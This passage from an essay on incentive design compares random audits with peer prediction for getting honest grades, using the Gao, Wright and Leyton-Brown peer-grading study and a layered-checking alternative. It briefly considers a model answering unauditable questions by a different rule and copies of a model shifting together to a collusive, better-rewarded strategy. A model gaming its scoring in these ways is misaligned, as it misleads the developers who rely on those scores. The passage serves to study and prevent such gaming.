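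Audits can extend honest scoring to anything that someone could pay to find out. In a drug trial, for instance, blood tests on a few random participants could check what they say about recent drinking. But no audit can establish what Julius Caesar dreamed or how Britain would have fared inside the European Union, and nobody today can measure the sea in 2100. These questions have no chance of being audited, so there is no score to multiply. A model that can recognise them could still answer them by a different rule from the one it uses for questions that might be audited.

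### Do audits need help from peer prediction?

If a scorer can check only a few answers, it seems sensible to use peer prediction for the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this usually makes things worse. (Gao also led the earlier experiment in which online workers settled on dishonest answers.)

The main example is a class whose students grade each other's essays, with teaching assistants regrading a random share. A student who reads an essay carefully will agree with the teaching assistant more often than one who only glances at its length. For essays that aren't regraded, the scorer can give students a fixed reward or reward them by peer prediction.

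Suppose a student would give up 1 point to avoid reading an essay carefully. When an assistant checks the grade, a student who read carefully earns 20 points on average and one who skimmed earns 10. If students earn a fixed number of points for unchecked essays, careful reading is worthwhile when the chance of a check, multiplied by the 10-point difference, is at least 1. Checking 10% of the essays is therefore enough, whatever the other students do.

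Now suppose students earn points by peer prediction on the unchecked essays. If they all skim, they agree about length and earn 5 points each. If they all read carefully, they agree less often about quality and earn 1 point each. If only one student reads carefully and the rest skim, that student earns nothing.

| Pay for unchecked essays | What the checks need to achieve | Share to check |
|---|---|---|
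| Fixed | Make careful reading best whatever others do | 10% |
| Peer prediction | Make careful reading best when everyone else skims | 40% |
| Peer prediction | Make a class of careful readers earn more than a class of skimmers | 36% |

Peer prediction requires more checks here because they have to outweigh what students gain by skimming together. Gao and colleagues prove that fixed pay never needs more checks than peer prediction if, with effortless reading and no checks, skimming together is an equilibrium that pays better than honesty. They show that many methods, including the many-question rules and the robust versions of the truth serum, meet this condition when students share an easily observed signal like length. Fixed pay also gives a stronger guarantee, because honesty is best regardless of what others do. Gao and colleagues report that an earlier grading system of this kind, which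 two of them helped design, worked well in a large class over three years.

The comparison holds peer prediction to a demanding standard, since honesty must be the equilibrium that rewards every student most. A scorer who trusts the students to settle on honesty could manage with far fewer checks. For copies of one model, though, the demanding standard seems right, because a training update can move them all to a better-rewarded strategy together. The proof does not cover methods that need to know the prior in advance, such as the original peer prediction method, or the original truth serum, which needs a very large crowd. It also compares methods only by how much checking they need, not by the total reward given to students.

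Another drawback of a fixed reward for a developer is that the model learns nothing from it, so all the learning has to come from the 2% of answers that someone checks. Peer scores provide feedback on every answer, which would be useful if the developer could rely on them.

Gao and colleagues describe a rival design by de Alfaro and colleagues that may need fewer checks. It arranges students in layers. Teaching assistants check only the top layer, and each layer's grades are used to check the layer below. The assistants' checks give the top layer a reason to grade honestly, which gives the next layer a reason to do the same, and so on down. If each student checked ten others, ten students at the top could support 100 below them and 1,000 below those, so the assistants would check fewer than 1% of the class. Students must know which layer they are in, and each layer's honesty depends on the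 layer above it. Somebody must still supply trustworthy answers to check the top layer, which a teaching assistant can do for an essay but nobody can yet do for the sea level in 2100.
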